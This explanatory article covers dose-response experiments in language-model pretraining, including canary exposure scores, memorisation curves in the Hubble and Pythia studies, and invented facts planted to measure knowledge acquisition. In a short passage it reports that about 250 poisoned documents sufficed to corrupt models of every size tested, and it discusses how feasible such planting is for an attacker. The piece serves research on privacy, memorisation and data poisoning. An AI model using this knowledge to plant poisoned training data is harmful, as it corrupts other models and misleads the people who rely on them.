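# Dose-response experiments in language-model pretraining: planting known numbers of documents and measuring the effect

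## What a dose-response experiment in pretraining measures

A dose-response experiment in language-model pretraining adds a known quantity of chosen text to a model's training data, varies that quantity, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The name comes from pharmacology and toxicology, where researchers give groups of subjects different amounts of a substance and plot the effect against the amount. The added text might be a secret string, an invented fact, a page meant to corrupt the model, or an essay about how AI systems behave. Experimenters want to know how much of this text it takes to change the model's behaviour, and whether that amount grows with the rest of the training data.

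A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network processes a very large corpus, mostly web pages. At each position it predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The network trains on planted pages in the same way as on every other page.

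A document is one unit of source text, such as a web page or an article. Training software joins documents end to end and cuts the stream into fixed-length sequences. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that a "document" in training may therefore be only a fragment of the original.

Later stages use less text. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the sizes for one openly documented model family: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion in a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and took a further 45 billion tokens for this family, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) observe in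 *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that midtraining has no standard definition. They use the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code or mathematics with general text. The stage matters when a dose is given as a percentage, because a million planted tokens make up 0.001% of a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens but only about 0.000017% of a pretraining run of 5.9 trillion.

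### The design

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes a controlled pretraining experiment as one in which researchers train models from scratch to isolate the effect of a targeted intervention, such as a change to the data. A dose-response experiment applies the intervention in graded amounts. Researchers write or collect the target documents, whose effect they want to measure, and mix them into the corpus at several doses, usually spaced by a constant multiple. After training, they run the same test at every dose and plot the results.

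One of the doses has to be zero. A model can complete a famous quotation or behave badly without the planted text, and the zero dose measures how often it does. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) included two kinds of zero dose in *Hubble*, a suite of open models for studying memorization. They trained each model twice, once on the ordinary corpus and once on the corpus with insertions. They also randomly assigned passages to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so some passages from the same pool were never inserted. Beforehand, they searched the corpus for documents that matched the planned insertions and removed 7,540 of them, because a passage already in the corpus does not have a true dose of zero.

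Assigning different passages to different doses lets one training run produce a whole dose-response curve. This works when each passage's effect is limited to that passage, as when a model memorises one passage and not another. Planting a disposition that changes the model's general behaviour requires a separate model for each dose, and these curves tend to have few points because each point takes a full training run. To save compute, Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten unrelated experiments into a single run of 210 billion tokens, and they devised a test for whether the experiments interfered with one another. Nadkarni and colleagues use less compute by returning to a saved intermediate state of a model, changing some of the documents that came next, and repeating only that part of the training.

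Experimenters must also decide what text, if any, the planted text replaces. If they append it, the model at the highest dose trains for longer than the model at zero. Replacing original text keeps the total constant, and Bordt and Pawelczyk did this for most of their inserted text. The lost text is negligible at a dose of a few thousandths of a percent, but at ten percent it may be large enough that the curve reflects the combined effect of more target text and less of everything else.

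### Count, share and dilution

The dose is the quantity of target text a model trains on. Researchers state it as a count (the absolute number of target documents seen in training, repeats included), as a number of tokens, or as a share, which is target tokens divided by all training tokens. For N target documents of L tokens each, in a corpus of D tokens,

share = N × L / D

In a hypothetical experiment, a team plants 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each, or half a million tokens, in a corpus of 20 billion tokens. The planted documents make up 0.0025% of the corpus. If the team plants the same documents in a corpus of 200 billion tokens, their share falls to 0.00025%. This is called dilution, where the number of target documents stays fixed while the share of clean data grows. To keep the share at 0.0025% in the larger corpus, the team would have to plant 10,000 documents.

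The same arithmetic applies to a real corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the suite's 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of its 500-billion-token corpus.

The number of planted documents doesn't determine how varied they are or how much text they contain. A thousand different pages and ten pages that each appear a hundred times both count as 1,000 documents, but they differ in repetitions, the number of times the same target text occurs. Documents of 2,000 tokens also add four times as many tokens as the same number of 500-token documents.

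As long as the corpus stays the same size, count and share rise and fall together, and a curve looks the same plotted against either. The choice between them matters only when the corpus size, D, changes, and then the forecasts differ greatly. If the effect depends on the count, the 1,000 documents work as well in 200 billion tokens as in 20 billion. If it depends on the share, the same effect in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens would take a million documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 malicious documents were enough at every model size they tested. The result drew attention because planting a thousand pages on the public web is a modest project for an attacker, while planting a million is an enormous one.

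### Chinchilla-optimal training and the confound it brings

Experiments that vary the size of the corpus often vary the size of the model at the same time, because of a rule about how to spend computing power. The computation that training takes is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a fixed budget can buy a larger network or more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best division. In one of their three analyses they fitted the model's prediction error, or loss, with the formula

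loss = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is not wholly predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the corpus grows, so a budget that goes almost entirely to one of them leaves the other term large. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. By their estimates a model of 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens and a model of 10 billion on 205.1 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model trained at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test the rule.

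When D = 20P, the target documents' share of the training data is N × L / (20 × P). For a fixed number of target documents, the share is therefore ten times smaller for a model with ten times the parameters. The table shows this for the 1,000 invented documents and includes two combinations that a strictly Chinchilla-optimal series leaves out.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of the 1,000 documents |
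|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.0025% |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 0.00025% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2 | 0.0025% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 | 0.00025% |

Suppose the planted behaviour appears equally often in the small model trained on 20 billion tokens and the large model trained on 200 billion. The extra clean text may not have weakened the behaviour. Or it may have weakened it, and the larger model compensated because it needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. A flat line across a Chinchilla-optimal series is consistent with both explanations, and Souly and colleagues mention both the weakening effect of clean text and the larger model's advantage in their introduction.

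Two other papers make the second account plausible. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that larger models reach a given loss in far fewer training steps, with an almost hundredfold difference between the smallest and largest models. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that the advantage of size is clearest on facts that occur rarely in the corpus, and planted documents are rare almost by design.

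Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a mechanism based on a simplified mathematical model, in which a network has room for a limited number of features and keeps those that reduce its total error most. A feature's value therefore depends on how often its task comes up and how much the feature helps when it does. The network keeps a rare feature only if it is more valuable than the weakest common feature the network has room for. A wider network has room for weaker features, so a rare feature can be less valuable and still be kept. In their simulations, narrow networks learned a rare task each time it appeared and forgot it before the next appearance, while wide ones kept what they had learned and built on it. If large language models work in the same way, the planted documents' share of the training data does matter, and larger models need a smaller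 share.

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to change the amount of data while keeping the model the same size, as in the first two rows of the table. If the effect weakens with more data, dilution is real, whatever the Chinchilla-optimal series shows. Wei and colleagues crossed two model sizes with two corpus sizes for this purpose. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, in addition to the optimal amount. Both checks cover a narrow range of corpus sizes, fivefold in the first and fourfold in the second, compared with more than twentyfold across Souly and colleagues' main series.

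*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and found it much the same under three ways of counting parameters. Developers now train on far more tokens per parameter, however, because a small model trained on more text costs less to run than a large one of equal quality. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 base models. Among those that use all their parameters for every token, the median is about 1,040 tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for models of 10 to 100 billion. At those medians, a model of 5 billion parameters would be trained on 5.2 trillion tokens and a model of 50 billion on 10.5 trillion. The larger model would have ten times the parameters but only twice the data, so a fixed number of documents would lose half its share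 of the training data, instead of the nine tenths it would lose at a constant ratio of 20. Results from a Chinchilla-optimal series therefore need some care when applied to commercial models, whose training data grows more slowly with model size.

### The shapes a curve can take

The simplest possible result is a threshold. For example, a model might behave the same with 10 or 100 target documents as with none, but show the planted behaviour nine times out of ten with 1,000. This would place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 1,000 documents, and only further runs could narrow that range.

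A log-linear curve climbs by the same amount each time the dose is multiplied by the same factor:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(dose)

If the rate of a behaviour rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, and 10 documents bring it to 12% and 100 bring it to 22%, then 1,000 bring it to 32%. The 90 documents added between 10 and 100 have the same effect as the 900 added between 100 and 1,000. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the zero dose has to be left out of the fitted line and shown as a separate baseline.

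Saturating curves rise and then level off at a ceiling. A common form for the rise above the baseline is M × dose / (dose + h), where M is the largest possible effect and h is the dose that produces half of it. Once the dose is several times h, more target text adds almost nothing to the effect, so comparing two doses on the plateau will make it look as if dose has no influence.

A non-monotone curve changes direction. The effect might grow at first and then shrink, perhaps because the target text begins to displace other useful training text. Detecting this requires intermediate doses, because an experimenter who compares only zero with one very high dose may find no difference and miss a peak between them.

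The same relation can look like several of these shapes, depending on the doses tested. An S-shaped curve on a logarithmic axis looks flat at the bottom, log-linear in the middle and saturated at the top. A team that tests only doses of 1 to 50 may therefore describe it differently from a team that tests only 500 to 5,000, even if neither makes a mistake.

### Why plant documents at all

A researcher can study repetition without planting documents, by counting how often various passages occur in a finished model's training data and checking whether the model reproduces the frequent ones more readily. This takes much less work, but frequent passages differ from rare ones in other ways. Licence notices and proverbs recur all over the web, and many are also short or formulaic and would be easy to predict after very few exposures. Wei and colleagues note that in observational studies generally,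 it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated.

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the terms of a clinical trial, with training on a text as the treatment and the model's ability to predict that text as the outcome. The causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, but only one of these can be measured for a given text in a given model. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the missing outcome. If chance alone decides which passages appear 64 times and which never appear, the two groups are alike on average in length, difficulty and fame, so the average outcome for the omitted passages estimates what it would have been for the others without training on them.

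Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. They add that the altered text need not be the only cause of the behaviour, and that the behaviour need not vanish when the text is removed. A curve from planted documents can thus show that more of the planted text produces more of the behaviour, even where ordinary web pages also encourage it. The curve is a less reliable guide to the effect of text that nobody planted, because a thousand pages generated from one template are more uniform than a thousand pages by different people on the same subject, and a model may learn from the two sets at different rates.

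## Canaries and copied passages planted at known repetition counts

Researchers first planted text in known quantities to measure a privacy risk. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on the emails of millions of people, and in principle it could have completed one user's sentence with another user's private details. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this risk. They added a sentence containing a randomly chosen number, such as "The random number is 281265017", to the training data and called it a canary. They then trained a model in the usual way and checked whether it assigned that number a higher probability than other numbers they could have planted.

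The digits are random, so nothing else in the corpus helps the model predict them. A strong preference for the planted number therefore almost certainly comes from the planted copies. The unused numbers serve as the zero dose.

### The exposure score

To score a canary, the experimenters compute the probability that the model gives to every possible version of the sentence, and sort the versions from most to least probable. The canary's position in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

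exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of 29.9. A canary ranked 1,000th scores 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. One in the middle of the list, at rank 500 million, scores 1, which is the median for numbers that nobody planted. Each extra point halves the number of guesses someone working down the list needs to reach the canary. The maximum depends on the format, so exposures are hard to compare across formats. A four-digit code, for example, has only 10,000 possible values and cannot score above 13.3.

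Scoring every alternative takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure from a sample. They fitted a smooth distribution to the sampled scores and used it to calculate how many of the remaining alternatives would outrank the canary.

When they planted the sentence above in 5 megabytes of financial news, the model ranked it first among the billion possibilities. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about one fifteenth as probable. Even so, a user who let the model choose the most likely digit at each step would not have obtained the secret, because the model gave 0 a higher probability than 2 as the first digit. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that the model's output does not reveal. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows pretraining, and separately measures whether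 the model produces the secret.

The dose-response results varied widely between models. In an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single insertion made the canary 1,000 times more likely than chance, and four were enough for the model to memorize it completely. For Smart Compose, Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion training sequences. Even 10,000 insertions made a canary only about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative (an exposure of 10).

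One insertion in 100,000 is the same share as 10,000 in a billion, and the two had about the same effect. The match may be a coincidence, since the two models had different tasks, canary formats and training schedules. Carlini and colleagues attribute Smart Compose's low exposure to its making fewer passes through its data than most of the other models. A model that makes 20 passes through its data trains on each inserted copy 20 times, so the number of insertions understates how many times the model trained on the canary.

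### The log-linear curve

Exposure works only for specially constructed text. To measure memorization of ordinary training data, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, studied passages that already recurred in the 825-gigabyte training corpus of GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from each group. They prompted a model with the start of each passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model continued it exactly for 50 tokens.

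The fraction of passages that could be extracted rose log-linearly with the number of copies, from very low at a handful of copies to much higher at several hundred. It also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Longer prompts increased it too, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

These passages occurred naturally in the training data, so the frequent ones might have been easier to guess. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so predictability explains only a small part of the overall rate. Comparing frequent and rare passages is still weaker evidence than assigning repetition counts at random, because a passage with hundreds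 of exact copies on the web probably also has many near-copies and partial quotations, which a count of exact matches omits.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, found the same curve under one training method and a different curve under another. To compare the methods, they trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens each, with books from Project Gutenberg making up roughly 5%. They cut the books into excerpts of 4,096 tokens and removed duplicates and excerpts that a model trained without the books already seemed to know. They divided the rest into 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts, balanced for how predictable the text was beforehand. The number of repetitions ranged from 1 in the lowest group to 128 in the highest.

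One model was trained left to right, as usual. The other was trained on a fill-in-the-middle format, which developers use to teach models to fill gaps in text or code. In this format, software cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle part to the end, so that the model predicts it from the text on both sides. The software cut each copy of an excerpt at newly chosen points.

To test for memorization, von Arx and Dieudonné gave each model 100 tokens of an excerpt and computed the probability of the next 32. They counted the passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%. Of the roughly 337,000 test passages, 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. Extraction from the left-to-right model grew logarithmically with the number of repetitions, as it had with natural duplicates. Extraction from the fill-in-the-middle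 model was low at small counts but grew roughly linearly, and at 128 repetitions it was higher than extraction from the left-to-right model.

Von Arx and Dieudonné's explanation is that left-to-right copies repeat the same prediction task, while each fill-in-the-middle copy poses a slightly different one, which spreads the learning over many partial reconstructions of the passage that accumulate more slowly. The log-linear curve is therefore not a general property of repetition. Even in this experiment, the number of repetitions at which the two curves crossed depended on the length of the continuation. The data end at 128 repetitions, so how far the straight line continues can't be determined from them.

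### A single exposure, and the model that receives it

Whether a model can memorize a passage after training on it only once, the lowest dose on the curve, matters a great deal for privacy. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used the shortcut described earlier, resuming training from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) rather than pretraining from scratch. The checkpoint came from Pythia, a family of openly documented models. They trained two models from it: a control on the original data that came next, and a treatment model on the same data with chosen sequences substituted at regular intervals. The 256-token sequences came from web pages newer than Pythia's corpus.

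To test single exposures, Huang, Yang and Potts planted a sequence in the first batch and measured the longest stretch that the model could reproduce exactly. A batch is the set of sequences that a model processes before one update of its parameters. With 128 sequences in a batch, the model of 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 12 tokens on average at its best, and about 5 when the sequence's tokens were shuffled. Larger batches shortened the stretches of ordinary text. An update averages over the whole batch, so each sequence has less influence in a larger one. Pythia's actual pretraining used batches of 1,024. They concluded that models below 6.9 billion parameters are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure in pretraining.

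They also examined passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced even though the corpus seemed to contain very few copies. Just over half were filled-in templates, and the prompt usually supplied the variable content. Others were variants of more common text, or patterns such as number sequences. In some cases the search for exact matches had missed copies, and in others a checkpoint from before the model trained on the passage could already produce it.

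The same method showed that a dose's effect depends on the model's state at the time. Huang, Yang and Potts planted sequences once every 50,000 training examples, starting from checkpoints after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 updates. The later checkpoints, which were better language models, memorized longer stretches. A 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40. Ordinary text was generally easier to memorize than shuffled text, which suggests that models store a passage partly by using what they have already learned about language. Canaries made of random digits or words may therefore understate how readily a model memorizes ordinary text.

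### Hubble: the same counts in a larger corpus

The Hubble suite of Wei and colleagues is the first experiment described here to enlarge the corpus while holding the model and the number of copies constant. The earlier ones varied the number of copies, the model or the training format. Hubble's eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions (standard, without planted text, and perturbed, with it). The smaller corpus is the first fifth of the larger. The planted material includes passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chats and questions from benchmark tests.

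Wei and colleagues inserted this material after joining the ordinary documents into training sequences of 2,048 tokens. For each insertion, they picked a sequence at random, placed the planted text between two of its documents with the usual end-of-document markers, and trimmed the sequence back to its original length without cutting the planted text. The perturbed model therefore trains on almost the same data as the standard model, in the same order. Unlike an ordinary document, a planted text is never split across two sequences, and no sequence contains more than one planted text.

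Wei and colleagues assigned the counts at random but kept most of them low, and the smaller datasets used only some of the six levels. For every text inserted 256 times, there were about 2 inserted 64 times, 5 inserted 16 times, 10 inserted 4 times, 10 inserted once, and 28 never inserted. This kept the planted text below 0.1% of either corpus. Having few texts at the high counts reduced precision only slightly, because results vary little among strongly memorized texts.

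ELLie, a test of how models interpret sentences with omitted words, lacked a true zero dose. Many of its questions share the same first sentence, and random assignment put some of these at zero copies and closely related ones at 16 or more. The perturbed models answered over half of the zero-copy questions correctly, while the standard models scored close to zero, and Wei and colleagues discarded ELLie as evidence on dilution. The invented biographies, which all follow one template, showed a milder spillover: the perturbed models predicted even the omitted biographies better than the standard models did. Comparing perturbed and standard models reveals such leaks, which a comparison within a single run would miss.

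The main result is that, in the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization on nearly all tasks rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. Training took 48,000 updates on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger, so a passage with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 updates in the first and once every 930 in the second.

This is direct evidence of dilution, because the model's size did not change. The comparison may understate the effect, because the model trained on more data is the better language model, and the Pythia experiments suggest that better models memorize more readily. The result contrasts with the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient.

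Wei and colleagues go further and conclude that a text's frequency relative to corpus size determines the risk of memorization. The same number of copies had different effects in the two corpora, which shows that the count alone does not determine the risk. To show that relative frequency is all that matters, an experiment would need to find equal effects at equal relative frequencies, for example with 16 copies in the smaller corpus and 80 in the larger.

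Heavily repeated text also remains detectable after fivefold dilution. Wei and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell planted texts from omitted ones by how well the model predicts them. The score in the table is the probability that the model predicts a randomly chosen planted text better than a randomly chosen omitted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. All four columns come from the 500-billion-token corpus, and the book passages are from little-read books.

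| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion parameters | Biographies, 1 billion parameters | Biographies, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.557 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.897 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For both kinds of text, the larger model scores about as high with 16 copies as the smaller one does with 64, so having eight times the parameters roughly makes up for having only a quarter as many copies. In a Chinchilla-optimal series, the larger model would also train on eight times the data, and an advantage of this size could hide much of the effect of diluting the copies in that extra data.

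The same results are also relevant to copyright traps, unique strings that an author hides in a published work to show later that a model trained on it. A single copy of a book passage would be almost useless as a trap, because even the larger model scores only 0.539. With 64 copies, detection is nearly certain in the larger model but still unreliable in the smaller one. Commercial developers train on far more text than Hubble's 500 billion tokens (Wei and colleagues give 15 trillion for Llama 3), so dilution would probably raise the number of copies needed. Many developers also remove duplicate text before training, which would eliminate some of the copies.

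### When the insertions stop early

Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. In each, they inserted the same copies during only one half or one quarter of the run, so the copies came closer together.

The finished model had not memorized the planted text when all the insertions fell in the first quarter of training, about 12,000 of the 48,000 updates. Putting them all in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the same copies over the whole run. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

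The late copies had this advantage even though Hubble's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls to a tenth of its peak over the run. The early copies lacked reinforcement during the remaining 36,000 updates. The same pattern had appeared on a smaller scale in the *Secret Sharer* experiments, where a canary appeared once in each pass through the data. Its exposure jumped after that batch, then fell gradually until the next pass.

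Forgetting of this kind would also explain dilution, since a larger corpus puts more training updates between one copy and the next. But the timing experiment used only the smaller, 1-billion-parameter models. In the simulations of *Why Larger Models Learn More*, wide networks retained more of a rare task between its appearances, so a larger language model might keep some of what these models lost.

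From these results, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers who have to train on sensitive text surround it with more data and place it early in training. Allegro Lab, the group behind the suite, has released the intermediate checkpoints and the optimizer states, which are the running records that the training algorithm uses to compute its updates. Other researchers can therefore resume a Hubble run with different insertions. Huang, Yang and Potts had to approximate these records for Pythia by training on a million examples before each of their main experiments.

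### Exact copies and reworded copies

Each repetition in the core Hubble models is an exact copy. In two further models, of 1 and 8 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues replaced the copies of each biography with different paraphrases. They generated the paraphrases with a language model and checked them for completeness. They did the same with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

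When the prompt contained the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked out the missing detail with 100% accuracy, compared with 89% for the model trained on reworded copies. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on reworded copies was more accurate at high repetition counts. It had learned the facts in a form that did not depend on the original sentences. Rewording the MMLU questions showed no such benefit, and both models trained on reworded questions scored no better than chance on the originals.

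## Invented facts planted during pretraining

The reworded biographies in Hubble showed that a model can learn a fact and its original sentence to different degrees. A model can complete a passage word for word by memorizing the sentence, but to answer a differently worded question about an invented person, it must have learned the fact. Several groups have therefore planted statements about people, companies and governments that do not exist, and tested models with new sentences about them. As with canaries, the model can learn these invented facts only from the planted documents.

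### A rise and a fall at every encounter

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked invented facts at each training step (one update on a batch of about 4 million tokens). They continued pretraining OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the original data, replacing part of every hundredth batch with planted text. GPT-4 had written 120 encyclopedia-style passages for this purpose, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times each as exact copies, another 40 appeared ten times each with a new paraphrase every time, and the last 40 appeared only once each. The planting ended after 1,000 steps, and the models then trained on ordinary text for 1,500 more steps.

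Each passage had 15 incomplete test sentences. Five came word for word from the passage, five reworded those, and five required the model to combine statements from different parts of the text. After every step, Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability the model gave the missing words.

This log probability jumped within a few steps of each encounter and then fell until the next one. The jumps were largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. The log probability rose overall with repeated encounters because each decline reversed only part of the preceding jump.

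To measure the forgetting, Chang and colleagues took the gain at its peak after the last encounter and calculated what fraction remained later. The fraction fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak:

fraction left at step t₂ = fraction left at step t₁ − a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, a was 0.25 for exact copies tested with reworded sentences. If the logarithm is base 10, which fits the paper's other figures, the model lost a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call the relation a power law, although the formula they fitted is logarithmic.

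Chang and colleagues extrapolated the line and estimated that the gain would be gone after about 95 billion tokens. The estimate is rough because they had followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last encounter. If a fact reappears only after its gain has vanished, the model has to start learning it from scratch each time, and longer training doesn't help. They call the longest interval between encounters that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They suggest that this threshold explains why models know little about obscure subjects, but add that its true value may differ from their estimates and probably varies with the kind of fact.

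The extrapolated interval also depends on batch size. It shrank from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion when the batches were one sixteenth the size. The two intervals are much closer when measured in training steps, at about 23,000 and 12,000.

The larger model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one. Checkpoints trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than those trained on 170 billion. Huang, Yang and Potts, however, found that later Pythia checkpoints reproduced longer stretches of planted text. The results may be compatible, because a better model already gives most words in an ordinary sentence a fairly high probability, so an equal gain may be enough to make them its top choice.

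### Paraphrases against exact copies

Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, even on the reworded test sentences, but the gain faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the planting ended, the two groups were at a similar level. The models trained on paraphrases did almost as well on reworded sentences as on copied ones. Chang and colleagues think removing duplicates from a corpus improves models partly because it slows forgetting.

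Their own measurements only partly support this. For the larger model, a on reworded sentences was 0.24 for copies and 0.20 for paraphrases at the earliest checkpoint, but 0.21 for both at the latest. In the runs with smaller batches, the gain from paraphrases faded slightly faster than the gain from copies at all three checkpoints. Each group also used different passages, which may explain part of any difference.

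The case for varied wording is stronger when the test is whether a model can apply a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on repeated statements of a fact with those fine-tuned on varied examples of it. Models trained on repeated statements often gave an approximately correct answer, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. They also had lower strict accuracy than the models trained on varied examples when questions required them to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason from a counterfactual.

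### How many encounters a model needs

Chang and colleagues tested only one or ten encounters with a fact, and always spaced the ten 100 training steps apart. They did not check whether the models could produce the answers. Their experiment shows how knowledge of a fact accumulates, but not how many encounters a model needs before it begins to answer correctly.

Two later experiments used more doses. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes planting 2,048 invented facts, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, in varied documents at several rates during pretraining. Models that had never trained on the facts answered multiple-choice questions about them at chance level, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the dose.

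*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a finished model, after further training on 40 false facts. Its acceptance rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. A log-linear curve through the first two values would reach 0.35 at 500 documents, so the measured curve flattens slightly at the top. A model that learns a fact for the first time in pretraining may need fewer documents, because it has less earlier knowledge to overcome.

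The response also differs between model families. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes continued training on sentences about invented people. Every person had the same number of sentences, while the relative exposure to a particular institution varied. The measured effect rose with exposure in all nine runs, but the average slope was about ten times as steep for the Ministral model (0.531) as for the Llama model (0.054).

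### A threshold in the mixing ratio

All these experiments planted few facts relative to the size of the model. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) planted hundreds of thousands of facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, and found that at some doses a model learned almost none of them, however often they appeared.

Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed the biographies into educational web pages and trained models from scratch. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that came from biographies. Each time a biography came up in training, they shuffled its five sentences and chose a new template for each from a set of five. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and requiring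 the exact answer. Random guessing would be right 0.44% of the time.

They trained models of 70 million parameters on 320,000 biographies and web text, for 32 billion tokens in total. At mixing ratios of 10% to 20%, accuracy was 0.4%, no better than guessing. It was 0.8% at a ratio of 25%, then rose to 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35%, 40.4% at 40% and 58.1% at 45%. These figures are averages over three runs, which differed little.

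All these runs had the same length, so this series alone can't separate the effect of the biographies' share of the training data from the effect of how many times each one was repeated. In another set of runs, Gu and colleagues separated the two by adjusting the length of training so that each model went through the biographies the same number of times. The table shows these runs and a much longer one, all using models with 70 million parameters. The figure of 400 follows from their statement that a 32-billion-token run at 10% repeats each biography about 100 times.

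| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Repetitions of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 20% | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

The first three rows differ only in the amount of web text; the model, biographies and count are the same. When the biographies were diluted fourfold, the model went from learning most of them to learning none. Repeating them more than seven times as often at the low ratio did not make up for the dilution. At intermediate ratios, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to the dilution down to a ratio of about 40%, and much faster below that.

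The threshold also depends on model size. Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters. At a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero up to some model size and then climbed quickly to over 60%. At higher ratios, smaller models could learn the biographies. They saw similar thresholds in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, in short runs with far fewer biographies.

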